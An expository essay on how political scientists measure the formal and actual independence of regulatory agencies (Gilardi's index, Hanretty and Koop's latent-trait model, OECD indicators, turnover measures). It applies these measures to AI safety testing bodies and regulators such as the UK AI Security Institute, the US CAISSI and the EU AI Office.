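# Measuring and designing the independence of AI safety regulators from industry

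## What it means for a regulator to be independent

A regulatory agency is a public body that writes, applies or enforces rules for an industry. It may license medicines, supervise banks or set the terms on which telephone companies share their networks. In an independent agency, officials make these decisions without direct control by elected politicians. Such agencies once existed mainly in the United States and in a few sectors such as finance, but since the 1990s governments in most countries have set them up in many areas, including energy prices and food safety.

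Politicians and regulated firms both have reasons to pressure a regulator. Political independence means that its decisions are free from interference by elected politicians and their appointees, while independence from industry means that they are free from steering by the firms it oversees. Researchers have mostly measured political independence, but an arrangement that increases one kind can reduce the other. For example, an agency funded by fees from regulated firms does not have to ask a minister for its budget, but its income depends on those firms. The political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi's index of legal independence counts such fees as increasing an agency's independence.

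A regulator's formal independence, which is the protection it has under the laws and rules that set it up, can differ from its actual independence, which is the freedom from interference it has in practice. In *The independence of regulatory authorities*, Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) divide actual independence into two parts. Officials form their own view of what regulation should achieve, and they can act on that view without outside constraint. Both parts are matters of degree, since no agency works in isolation.

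Sweden's financial regulator has high formal independence but seems to have little independence from politicians in practice. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, appears to have more independence in practice than on paper. Officials at the Swiss Competition Commission had considerable freedom from politicians, but Maggetti's analysis of newspaper coverage from 2006 and 2007 found that this had not secured the commission's credibility in the press. Gilardi and Maggetti suggest that an agency also has to look autonomous from the industries it regulates. The evidence is thin (two agencies, and the perceptions of journalists), but it suggests that a measure of political independence alone would miss how autonomous an agency looks from industry.

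### Why governments delegate

The usual justification for giving power to officials whom voters cannot remove is credible commitment. Politicians who promise stable rules may later have good reason to break that promise, and investors know it. When governments opened utility markets that a state-owned monopoly had dominated, they needed private firms to invest in a business that a later minister could ruin. An agency outside the minister's control made the promise of stable rules easier to believe. Politicians who expect to lose office have a related motive, because an independent agency makes it harder for their successors to undo a policy. The other standard argument is that specialists can settle technical questions more efficiently than a legislature can.

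Gilardi's data on 16 countries and seven sectors fit the credibility argument fairly well. Utilities regulators had significantly more formal independence than regulators of food safety, pharmaceuticals and the environment, and agencies in countries with high political uncertainty also had more. The argument is weaker at explaining why so many governments created independent agencies. Much of the spread was imitation, as governments became more likely to add an independent regulator when more of them already existed in other countries and sectors. Eventually, in some sectors, anyone who wanted a different arrangement had to justify it. According to Gilardi and Maggetti, the question of whether independence makes agencies perform better remains largely unanswered.

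A body that checks AI models for dangerous abilities looks more like a food safety agency than a telecoms regulator. If the comparison holds, it is the kind of regulator that governments have tended to give less legal protection.

### Regulatory capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler made the classic case that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly to their benefit, for example by keeping competitors out. On this view, regulators are normally captured by industry. Maggetti's comparison of 16 European agencies does not support so broad a claim, since neither politicians nor regulated industries systematically controlled the agencies.

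Later scholars defined capture more narrowly. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, reserves the word for regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, turns away from the public interest and towards its own. A charge of capture therefore needs evidence that the industry influenced the policy and that the outcome was against the public interest. Under this definition, a failed lobbying campaign is not capture, and neither is a correct decision that pleases a company, such as the approval of a safe drug.

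A regulator can also fail badly without evidence of capture. Britain's Financial Services Authority had more than 2,500 staff, important powers, and formal and actual independence. Critics still blamed its "light-touch" approach for its failure to prevent the financial crisis of 2008–2010. Gilardi and Maggetti point instead to structural weaknesses in such all-in-one supervisors, including unclear objectives and moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. Calling the episode capture in the strict sense would require evidence that the banks' influence produced the light-touch approach.

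Showing that a decision went against the public interest is the harder half of the test for AI, because it requires a standard of acceptable risk, which governments have barely begun to set. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten critical gaps in the United Kingdom's framework for AI safety. The first is the absence of definitions of acceptable harm and of risk thresholds. Without them, an outsider can rarely prove that a lenient assessment amounted to capture. It is easier to assess independence from industry by finding out whether a company had the means to steer the assessors, though this does not show that the company used them.

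### Testing bodies and regulators

Some public bodies that deal with advanced AI have no power to regulate it. A regulator can make binding rules, monitor compliance or punish breaches. A testing body examines models and reports what it finds, but it has no legal power to make a company share a model. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the institutes that the British, American and Japanese governments set up in 2023 and 2024 were all technical bodies without regulatory powers.

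The US center is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and took its present name, CAISSI, in 2026. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluates models for national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. As of late June 2026, the center had no statute of its own, but a House committee had voted unanimously for a bill to provide one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The center was still operating in December 2026, when NIST was taking public comments on its draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra ability a model gives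 its user.

The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government founded in November 2023, tests models before their release and researches the risks of advanced AI. It cannot compel companies to share their models, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stated in November 2026 that it "is not a regulator". That year the government closed the institute's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and split the department's work among two other departments and the Cabinet Office. On 30 November the web page for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) still listed the closed department as the institute's parent.

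The European Commission's AI Office opened in early 2024 to apply the EU's AI Act and, unlike the institutes, has a mandate to regulate. As adopted in 2024, the Act lets the Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and, from August 2026, fine developers that break the rules.

New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, puts binding duties on large AI developers. According to her announcement, the office planned under the law will be part of the state's Department of Financial Services and will assess those developers and report every year. It will share enforcement with the attorney general, who will handle lawsuits over breaches.

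A regulator can have legal powers without being politically independent. The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, and New York's office would be part of a department whose head the governor appoints. Neither arrangement gives officials the distance from politicians that scholars usually mean by agency independence.

A testing body cannot block a release, so its independence concerns other decisions that a company might want to influence: which models it tests, how hard it probes them and whether it publishes the results. A company has less to gain from influencing a testing body than from influencing a regulator that can block releases, but it has more leverage, because the testers need its permission to do their work.

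### Four channels of influence

Firms can influence a public body through jobs, money, information and political pressure. Maggetti's indicators of actual independence from industry partly overlap with this list. They include how often staff move between agency and industry, how often the two sides are in contact, whether the agency's budget is adequate and what other professional work its board members do. All four forms of influence are harder to guard against in advanced AI, partly because so few companies build the leading models. When the White House arranged a meeting on model testing in August 2026, it reportedly invited three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (Rozen 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

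Jobs matter to independence because officials often come from the industry they oversee or hope to work there later. Scholars disagree about the effect, since an official might go easy on a future employer or might regulate more skillfully to impress one. In AI, the relevant expertise is rare, and the companies being tested compete for the same people with higher pay. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the UK institute with drawing top technical talent into government even though it pays less than the private sector. This is good evidence about recruitment but little evidence about where those people expect to work next. In the United States, the bill to put the center into law would cap the number of "critical technical experts" it could hire. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, proposed lifting the cap but withdrew the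 amendment because nobody yet knew the right number.

A regulator can depend on firms when they pay its costs, and also when public funding is so low that officials cannot do the job without the firms' help. The US center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million a year. He called that insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it. OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give the center more money. A company can have good reasons to want a competent tester, but officials whose budget grows with a company's support have some reason to stay on good terms with it.

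AI differs most from older industries in how regulators get information. American car safety officials can crash a car with a dummy inside and publish the data. The developer of an unreleased AI model controls the computers that hold it and decides who may examine it and how closely. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) slightly overstates the problem when it describes safety claims about AI as resting entirely on evaluations that companies produce or on outside assessors that companies select, since the UK institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. But the institute could do so only because the companies let it in, and its access depends on their continuing goodwill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee added that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies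 will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the public and company assessments of a model differ.

The terms of the testing can also be secret. In August 2026 the Trump administration finalised voluntary tests of how well the most advanced American models can hack computer systems. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration did not release the framework to the public at the time. Outsiders cannot judge how demanding the framework is if they cannot see what the companies and the government agreed.

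A firm that cannot persuade a regulator's officials may persuade the politicians who appoint them or set their budget. When a minister then presses the agency on the firm's behalf, the agency loses independence from both politicians and industry, and a researcher who records only the minister's interference will miss the firm's influence. Gilardi and Maggetti claim that an agency cannot serve two masters, so one with little independence from politicians should be highly independent of industry. That is plausible when politicians and firms want different things, but it fails when they want the same thing.

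In AI, the interests of governments and leading companies often align, because governments see the companies as national assets. The US center's official tasks include evaluating the companies' models, serving as the industry's main point of contact in government, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by other countries. In November 2026, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the center might now change or withhold findings in deference to the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more funding. The reporting shows that the center has moved closer to politicians, but it gives no example of a finding altered for a company.

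## How legal independence is scored

To compare the legal protection of many agencies, researchers answer the same questions about each agency's founding law, score each answer and average the scores. Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, did this for 106 regulators in seven sectors and 17 countries (the EU's members before its 2004 enlargement, plus Norway and Switzerland). His index measures formal independence from elected politicians, and several later indices include questions from it.

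### Gilardi's index

The index has 21 questions in five groups:

- **Agency head (six questions).** How long is the term, who appoints the head, and on what grounds can anyone dismiss them? May the head hold another government office or serve a second term, and does the law require the head to be independent?
- **Board members (six questions).** These repeat the questions about the head.
- **Government and parliament (four questions).** Does the law state that the agency is independent? What must the agency report to the government, and what to parliament? Who, apart from a court, can overturn its decisions?
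- **Finances and organisation (four questions).** Where does the budget come from, and who controls it? Who decides the agency's internal structure, and who hires and fires its staff?
- **Powers (one question).** Does the agency regulate alone, share the job with another body or only give advice?

Every answer has a score between 0 (no independence) and 1 (full independence). A term of more than eight years scores 1.00, a five-year term 0.60 and a post with no fixed term 0. The score is 0 if one or two ministers choose the head, 0.25 if the whole government does, 0.50 if parliament does and 1.00 if the agency's own board does.

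Gilardi averages the answers within each group of questions and then averages the five group scores, so questions in smaller groups count for more. The single question about the agency's powers makes up 20% of the final score, while each question about the agency's head makes up about 3%.

Gilardi sent agency officials questionnaires that asked only about procedures written in statutes. In 23 of the 106 cases, a ministry regulated the sector and no separate agency existed, so he scored these as 0. The highest score was 0.83, so no agency had full formal independence.

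Telecoms and electricity regulators scored, on average, about twice as high as regulators for health, food and the environment, with financial and competition authorities in between. Average scores were much lower in Germany and Switzerland than in the United Kingdom, Ireland, France and Sweden. Some agencies scored far from their sector's average. For example, Sweden's medicines regulator scored 0.69 and Spain's electricity regulator 0.44.

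Part of the difference between sectors comes from scores of zero, which mean that no agency existed. Gilardi's simplest statistical model puts utilities regulators 0.32 above the health, food and environment group, after allowing for differences in national politics. That figure reflects both whether a government created an agency and how well the law protected it. When he modelled the two steps separately, utilities regulators scored only 0.13 higher than the other agencies that existed. He warns against trusting the second model's estimates, but they suggest that many of the low scores reflect the absence of an agency rather than a weak statute.

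### A worked example

Consider an invented agency that tests products and shares the power to ban them with a ministry. Fees from manufacturers pay for it.

| Group | What the law provides | Answer scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Five-year term; one minister appoints; dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy; no other government office; one renewal; independence required | 0.60, 0, 0.67, 1, 0.50, 1 | 0.63 |
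| Board | Four-year term; the whole government appoints; nothing on dismissal or other offices; unlimited renewals; independence not required | 0.40, 0.25, 0.33, 0, 0, 0 | 0.16 |
| Government and parliament | Independence stated; annual reports to both, for information only; a specialised body can overturn decisions | 1, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Finances and organisation | Industry fees; joint control of the budget with the government; agency decides its own structure and staffing | 1, 0.33, 1, 1 | 0.83 |
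| Powers | Shared with the government | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The average of the five groups is 0.53. If all 21 questions counted equally, the score would be 0.54. Without the question about powers, the average of the other four groups would be 0.59. If only the head and the board counted, on the theory that politicians mostly control agencies through the people in charge, the score would fall to 0.40.

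These choices can change a ranking. An agency that averaged 0.50 in every group would score 0.50 under any set of weights. It would rank below the invented agency under Gilardi's weights, but well above it if only the head and board counted.

The powers question alone also has a large effect. The invented agency's score would fall to 0.48 if the law limited it to giving advice and rise to 0.68 if the law gave it sole authority over bans, although neither change would affect anyone's means of interfering with its work. A testing body without binding powers therefore loses a fifth of the available score, however well the law protects it.

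### Powers, silence and arbitrary weights

Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, raised several objections to Gilardi's index and others like it, the first being that they mix an agency's powers with its independence. An agency with many powers may still use them as a minister wishes, and one with few may use them freely. Mixing the two also spoils any later test of whether independence works. Some indices of telecoms regulators, for example, count the power to settle disputes between networks as a form of independence. If regulators with high scores then achieve lower network charges, nobody can tell whether their independence or their powers lowered the charges.

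Laws that leave a point out are also hard to score. Gilardi gives 0 both to a law that allows board members to hold government office and to a law that does not mention the subject. Yet legislators may have left it out because they thought it obvious that no minister would sit on the board. A well-known index of central banks treats a law with no rules on dismissal as if it prohibited dismissal, while Gilardi gives such a law a low score.

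Hanretty and Koop also questioned how some answers are ranked and how far apart their scores are. Gilardi treats appointment by parliament as more independent than appointment by the government, but a government with a parliamentary majority may control both. He scores reappointment 1 if the law forbids it, 0.5 if it allows one renewal and 0 if it allows more. The steps are equal, but the second may matter less, because an official who has served two terms may want to retire and have little to fear from a minister who could refuse a third.

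The last objection is to the weights. Gilardi weighted his groups of questions equally because he had no evidence that one group mattered more than another. But a question in a small group then counts for more than one in a large group, so the weights still depend on someone's decision about how to group the questions.

### Independence as a hidden trait

Hanretty and Koop's alternative comes from educational testing. An examiner cannot observe a pupil's ability directly, but can estimate it from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The same pattern shows which questions are hard and which measure ability poorly. In their model, the agencies are the pupils, the legal provisions are the questions, and formal independence is the unobserved ability.

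Hanretty and Koop surveyed regulators around the world in Gilardi's seven sectors, drawing on a list of 502 organisations, and obtained answers about 175 agencies. They asked about all the provisions in Gilardi's index but recorded separately whether the law addressed each one. They avoided the word "independence" so that officials would be less tempted to make their agency look good. To check the answers, they coded the statutes of the 20 European competition authorities that had replied, and their coding agreed well with the officials' answers (0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agencies in richer countries were more likely to reply, so the results may not hold for poorer countries.

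The core of the model is one equation:

yᵢⱼ = αⱼ + βⱼθᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here *i* is an agency and *j* is a question about its law. The terms work as follows:

- **θᵢ** is the agency's hidden level of formal independence, which the model estimates.
- **αⱼ** captures how easily agencies in general reach the more independent answers to the question.
- **βⱼ**, the discrimination parameter, is how strongly the answer depends on the agency's independence. If it is near zero, the answer tells a researcher almost nothing about independence. If it is negative, the supposedly independent answers are more common among the less independent agencies.
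- **εᵢⱼ** is random noise.

The result, yᵢⱼ, is continuous and unobserved. Cut-points divide it into the answers in the data, such as a term of four, five or six years. The model estimates the cut-points too, so the step from four years to five need not equal the step from five to six.

β determines how well a question separates more independent agencies from less independent ones. Suppose a yes-or-no question has α at 0, a cut-point at 0 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. An agency with θ = 0 has a 50% chance of the more independent answer, whatever β is. For an agency with θ = 1, the chance is 93% if β is 1.5 but only 54% if β is 0.1.

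Four of Gilardi's questions failed this test: who appoints the head, who appoints the board, what the agency must report to parliament, and whether it has sole authority in its field. The question about sole authority had a discrimination parameter close to zero, which supports the objection that an agency's powers are separate from its independence. Agencies with heavier reporting duties to parliament tended to have more formal independence, whereas Gilardi coded such duties as reducing independence. Hanretty and Koop re-estimated the model without these four questions.

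The question about how long board members serve was the most useful, because it had a large discrimination parameter and its answers covered a wide range of independence. Provisions about the head and board generally counted for more than in Gilardi's index, and provisions about running the organisation counted for less. Only highly independent agencies tended to have full control of their internal structure, or heads with terms of more than six years. Even agencies with little protection commonly had a limit on reappointment and a budget controlled by an audit office.

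A missing rule indicated different levels of independence depending on its subject. Where a law set no term of office, the agency usually had little formal independence, as Gilardi assumed. Where a law did not mention dismissal, the agency could have more independence than one with an explicit but weak dismissal rule.

When Hanretty and Koop rescored Gilardi's 106 regulators with the new method, the gaps between sectors remained, at 0.29 for utilities and 0.23 for finance and competition. But they did not reproduce Gilardi's finding that formal independence falls again in countries where governments change very often. Their scores matched ratings of 16 agencies' actual independence slightly better than Gilardi's did, though neither correlation was statistically significant.

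The model replaces arbitrary weights with estimated ones, but the estimates only show which protections tend to occur together. A protection can matter a great deal without being part of that pattern. For example, a minister's right to choose the head might be a powerful means of control even though it is a weak predictor of the rest of the statute. Hanretty and Koop accept that appointment might still affect actual independence. Nearly all the questions concern politicians, so the trait they have in common is political independence. A good question about independence from industry could look like a bad one in this model because it measures a different trait.

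### Scoring EU agencies

An index for EU agencies, such as the European Medicines Agency, needs different questions because these agencies answer to the European Commission, the European Parliament and the Council, in which national ministers sit. Ruffing and Weinrich's *Mapping the European administrative space* scores all 38 agencies on 24 questions in five equally weighted groups. Some of the questions have no counterpart in Gilardi's list, including how many votes the EU institutions hold on an agency's board and how large a majority the board needs for a decision. The index also treats an agency head's duty to report to the European Parliament as increasing independence, because the duty gives the head a counterweight to the Commission.

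Preliminary scores ranged from 0.30 for the EU's translation centre to 0.79 for the Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks. Half the agencies scored between 0.43 and 0.57. The AI Office has no score because it is not a separate agency.

Ruffing and Weinrich accepted the objection about powers. In an earlier index of EU agencies, one question, whether an agency could make binding decisions, made up a quarter of the score. They replaced it with a question about how far EU institutions can interfere in an agency's decisions, which accounts for about 7%. The new question still partly measures powers rather than independence. An agency that can make binding decisions without anyone's consent scores 1, and one that only provides information scores 0, however freely it decides what to publish.

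They did not adopt Hanretty and Koop's model because 38 agencies were too few for it, and because they wanted to measure each agency against an ideal of complete independence rather than against the other agencies. Their scores therefore still depend on their choice of groups and weights.

### The OECD's indicators

The main scores meant to cover independence from industry as well as from politicians are published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which says their independence component measures freedom from undue influence by "both the political power and the regulated sectors". The scores cover economic regulators in energy, communications, transport and water, and the first two editions left out the United States.

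*The 2023 Indicators on the Governance of Sector Regulators* (Van Langen, Prieto La Noire et al., 2025) analyses the latest edition of the OECD's indicators, which covers 149 regulators in 42 countries. The indicators have three components, which are independence, accountability and scope of action (the range of tasks a regulator carries out). The OECD scores powers separately, which avoids the problem that Hanretty and Koop found in Gilardi's index.

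*The governance of sector regulators*, the chapter on the 2018 edition, explains that the OECD weights questions equally to avoid judging which matter more. It correctly adds that equal weighting is still a choice of weights.

Legal protection hardly changed between 2018 and 2023. The average independence score in OECD countries rose from 4.11 to 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 6 is best, according to the OECD's *Governance of sector regulators*. Energy stayed at 4.36 and water at 4.39. Air transport had the lowest score and rose only from 3.67 to 3.70. Accountability scores improved more, from 4.29 to 4.44. Independent panels took part in choosing the leaders of only 46% of regulators.

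Independence from industry may have changed even though the published average stayed nearly constant, because stronger protection from ministers could have offset weaker protection from firms.

### How many questions concern industry

*Regulatory Management Practices in OECD Countries* (Koske, Naru and colleagues, 2016) gives the scoring rules for the 2013 edition of the OECD's questionnaire, whose questions can therefore be compared with those of the other indices. The OECD later revised the questionnaire, so the count below applies only to the 2013 edition.

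| Index | Questions on independence | Questions that concern industry | Effect of funding by industry fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilardi | 21 | 1 | Best score |
| Hanretty and Koop | 17, after dropping four | 1 | Most independent answer |
| Ruffing and Weinrich | 24 | 1 | Best score |
| Koske and colleagues | 11 | 3 | Worst score, if fees exceed 70% of the budget |

In the first three indices, only the funding question relates to industry. Ruffing and Weinrich state that they do not measure independence from interest groups, and they leave out whether private actors sit on an agency's board or advise it.

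If the invented agency were funded entirely by the government instead of by industry fees, its Gilardi score would fall by 0.05, but its score under the OECD's 2013 rules would not change, because those rules rate complete dependence on government as badly as complete dependence on industry. The OECD score would improve only if the agency had no dominant source of money. It would then improve by two points out of six, because the budget question makes up a third of the independence score.

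The OECD's other two questions about industry ask whether an agency's leaders may hold posts in government or the regulated industry while in office, and whether they may take jobs there afterwards. On later jobs, the best-scoring answer is a cooling-off period, during which a former official may not take certain jobs, or a rule that the agency must consent. A complete ban gets a middling score. Both questions combine government with industry, so it is unclear which answer fits a law that restricts only one of them. Another question, on how the agency recruits most of its staff, treats secondment from government bodies as a weakness but has no option for secondment from companies.

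A researcher therefore cannot extract a score for independence from industry by picking out the relevant questions. The rule that powers are not independence also causes a problem. The OECD asks whether a regulator can force firms to hand over information, and counts the answer under scope of action rather than independence. This is right for measuring independence from politicians, because the power does not restrain a minister. But a regulator that cannot demand information has to keep firms willing to provide it, so the power belongs in a score for independence from industry.

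## Whether legal protection produces independence in practice

A legal score records what the law lets politicians do to an agency. To find out what politicians actually do, researchers mostly study the careers of the people who run agencies. Appointments and departures are public, so researchers can count them across dozens of countries without asking officials whether ministers put pressure on them. These measures are meant to capture independence from politicians, although industry can incidentally affect them.

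### Clues in the careers of agency heads

The approach began with central banks. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) counted how often central banks in up to 72 countries changed governor between 1950 and 1989. The turnover rate is the average number of changes per year, so a rate of 0.25 means that governors last four years on average. Rates ranged from 0.03 in Iceland to 0.93 in Argentina, where the average governor lasted about 13 months. Argentine law set a four-year term, but by tradition governors offered to resign whenever the government, or just the finance minister, changed.

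Argentina was an extreme case, but across all the countries, legal independence had practically no correlation with how often governors left. The legal length of a governor's term, together with the decade, explained only about 7% of the variation in turnover.

A government that often replaces its central bank governor has many chances to pick someone obliging, and a governor who expects to leave before the next election has little reason to plan beyond it. Because most countries go at least four years between elections, Cukierman and colleagues estimate that turnover starts to threaten independence somewhere between 0.20 and 0.25 changes of governor a year, or one every four to five years. Below that range, turnover is a much less informative measure of independence. No industrial country averaged more than 0.20, so turnover probably cannot rank those countries by independence.

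A low turnover rate is also ambiguous, because a compliant governor may stay for decades. Cukierman and colleagues thought this probably explained the very low rates in Iceland, Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom. But a governor who has kept prices stable through several governments may acquire a reputation that makes ministers reluctant to interfere.

The timing of a departure is better evidence of its cause. *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) measures regulators' political vulnerability as the share of government changes followed within six months by a new agency head. This counts some coincidences, such as a term that happens to end just after an election, and misses slower replacements. Labour took power in Britain in 1997, for example, but ministers had no chance to refuse the Conservative-appointed head of the Office of Fair Trading a second term until 2000.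 The measure also requires several changes of government, so it is nearly useless for AI safety bodies founded in 2023 or later.

Gilardi and Maggetti's indicators of actual independence also include whether appointees have ties to a governing party. This can identify a loyal agency head who stays for years and so looks independent when measured by turnover. But party membership is a poor predictor of obedience. Jens Kampmann, a former Social Democrat, ran Denmark's environmental regulator from 1978 to 1990, mostly under Conservative-led governments. A career civil servant with no party ties may be more compliant. Strong legal protection might even encourage partisan appointments, since a minister who cannot dismiss or overrule an agency head has more reason to choose an ally.

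None of these measures detects pressure on an agency head who stays in the job. *The sad myth of independent agencies*, a commentary from the American think tank AEI, describes a presidential order for the heads of US independent agencies to align their priorities with the administration's. A head who complies keeps the job, so the agency's turnover rate stays low.

Measuring independence by turnover can also confuse independence from politicians with independence from industry. A head who resigns for a better-paid job at a regulated company makes the agency look less independent of politicians, even if politicians played no part. In Portugal, the government declined to reappoint the chairman of the competition authority, Abel Mateus, after he clashed with ministers over tough antitrust measures against former state-owned utilities. By Hanretty and Koop's measures, his departure is a sign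 of political interference, but the utilities also had reason to welcome it.

### The average effect of the law

Hanretty and Koop used these career measures to test whether agencies with stronger statutory protection are more independent in practice. They collected the dates in office of 321 chief executives at 87 agencies in 17 West European countries. The agencies covered Gilardi's seven sectors, and Hanretty and Koop measured formal independence using their rescored version of his data.

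Their measure of actual independence combines turnover and vulnerability:

A = 1 − (T + V) / 2

Here T is an agency's turnover rate and V its political vulnerability, each measured in standard deviations above or below the average agency. An average agency therefore scores 1, and a higher score means more independence. The Office of Fair Trading had a turnover rate of 0.16, slightly below the average of 0.19, but a new head followed 25% of government changes, against an average of 9%. That makes T about −0.25 and V about 1.14, for a score of roughly 0.55. Sweden's environmental agency, whose heads lasted about 14 years on average and never left soon after a change of government, scores about 1.8.

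Hanretty and Koop checked whether long service might reflect obedience. They found 26 agency heads who had served for at least 12 years. Eighteen of them worked at agencies where no change of government had brought a new head within six months. The biographies of the other eight did not suggest subservience. One of them, Gordon Borrie, ran the Office of Fair Trading for 16 years, mostly under Conservative governments, and later sat in the House of Lords for Labour. This is reassuring, but a head who adapted to every new government would also keep the job.

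The statistical model gives each country its own baseline, because agencies in the same country share a political system. Leaving out the control variables, it is:

A = country baseline + 1.12 × F + 1.40 × R + 0.17 × P + error

- **F** is formal independence, which ran from 0 to 0.99 in the sample.
- **R** is the World Bank's rating of the rule of law in the country.
- **P** is the number of veto players, meaning the parties or institutions whose agreement a change of policy requires.

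Formal independence, the rule of law and veto players all had statistically significant effects on actual independence. An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence (0.22) was associated with a rise of about 0.25 in actual independence, which had a standard deviation of 0.82 among agencies. A comparable increase in the rule of law, about the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, was associated with a rise of about 0.56. Veto players had about as large an effect as formal independence. The political importance of the agency's field had no detectable effect.

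For political vulnerability alone, one standard deviation more legal protection was associated with a drop of about four percentage points in the share of government changes followed by a new agency head within six months, a substantial reduction from the average of 9%. The association with turnover alone was weaker and significant only at the 10% level. The results also depend somewhat on the six-month window. When Hanretty and Koop extended it to nine or twelve months, the effect of legal protection was just short of significance even at the 10% level.

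After the 2004 election, Greece's new government replaced the entire board of the country's financial markets regulator. Germany's BaFin scored almost 2.25 points higher than the Greek regulator for actual independence. According to the model, Greece could close that gap only by becoming as law-abiding as Norway and also giving its regulator the third-strongest legal protection in the sample. A legislature can strengthen legal protection, but that alone would not be enough.

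### Exceptions in both directions

In *De facto independence after delegation*, Maggetti (2007) asked whether an agency needs legal protection to be independent in practice, and whether legal protection guarantees it. He compared 16 regulators of finance, telecoms or competition in ten West European countries.

Besides departures, his evidence on political independence covered how often people moved between politics and the agency, how often the two sides were in contact, how much politicians influenced the agency's budget, organisation and regulatory decisions, and whether appointments were partisan. He also measured vulnerability by the share of heads who left before completing two-thirds of their term. He placed each agency on a ranked scale and assessed independence from regulated firms separately.

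Maggetti analysed the cases with fuzzy sets, in which an agency can belong to a set to any degree between 0 and 1. Each agency has one membership score for legal protection and another for independence in practice. If legal protection is sufficient for independence in practice, no agency's practical score should be lower than its legal score, and if it is necessary, none should be higher. Analysts usually tolerate a few exceptions to either rule.

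Maggetti studied 16 agencies and concluded that formal, legal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. The Dutch telecoms regulator had strong legal protection but little independence in practice, which suggests that legal protection is not enough. Sweden's competition authority was more independent in practice than in law, which counts against legal protection being necessary.

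Maggetti did find conditions that went with high actual independence in the cases he studied. One was an agency's age, perhaps because agencies gain autonomy as they get older. Strong legal protection was another, but only when combined with several veto players. A law that limits ministers' power over an agency may work better when no single party can change the law or organise a reprisal alone.

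Gilardi and Maggetti also fitted a straight line to the 16 agencies. An increase of 1 in formal independence went with an increase of 0.37 in actual independence, but the standard error was 0.43, and formal independence explained only 5% of the variation in actual independence. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a one-for-one effect, so the lack of a significant slope is weak evidence that the law does not matter. The exceptions are better evidence, because a few clear cases are enough to show that a statute does not guarantee independence.

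### How both findings can be true

Hanretty and Koop estimated an average effect after allowing for differences between countries, while Maggetti looked for a rule that held in nearly every case. Four invented agencies, scored from 0 to 1, show how a law can have an effect without there being any such rule:

| Agency | Country | Legal protection | Independence in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong rule of law | 0.3 | 0.5 |
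| B | Strong rule of law | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | Weak rule of law | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| D | Weak rule of law | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Within each country, the agency that scores 0.2 higher on legal protection also scores 0.2 higher on independence in practice, but across all four agencies the correlation is exactly zero. Legal protection is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice, because Agency A has more independence than one would expect from its statute and Agency D has less.

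Before any adjustment, the correlation between formal and actual independence in Hanretty and Koop's 87 agencies was only 0.03. An effect of formal independence appeared once they compared agencies in countries with a similar rule of law and similar numbers of veto players. This may be partly because European governments tended to write stronger protections where other restraints were weaker. Gilardi found more formal independence in countries with fewer veto players, where Hanretty and Koop's model predicts less independence in practice.

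The studies also measured different things. A minister who controls an agency's budget but leaves its head alone would lower the agency's score in Maggetti's study but not change it in Hanretty and Koop's. Still, the measures overlap, with a correlation of 0.67 between Hanretty and Koop's measure and Maggetti's figures for early departures. The studies disagree more clearly about age. Hanretty and Koop found that it had no significant effect, but their data covered each agency's whole life and could not show how an agency changed over time.

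Together the studies suggest that a good statute makes an agency more likely to be independent, though how much more depends heavily on the country. An index of statutes can show which agencies politicians could easily control by legal means, but not whether an agency is free of their control in practice.

### Whether independent agencies do better work

Even real independence is valuable only if it leads to better decisions, and those decisions lead to better results. Each step makes the evidence harder to interpret, because results such as inflation or investment depend on much more than one agency.

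For central banks, the link between independence and inflation depended on how researchers measured independence. Cukierman and colleagues found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, high turnover of governors was associated with high inflation. Argentina, Peru and Nicaragua had some of the highest inflation in the sample even though their central banks ranked above the median for legal independence. This fits the idea that a statute matters mostly where politicians follow it. However, inflation could also cause turnover, since a government may dismiss a governor because prices are rising.

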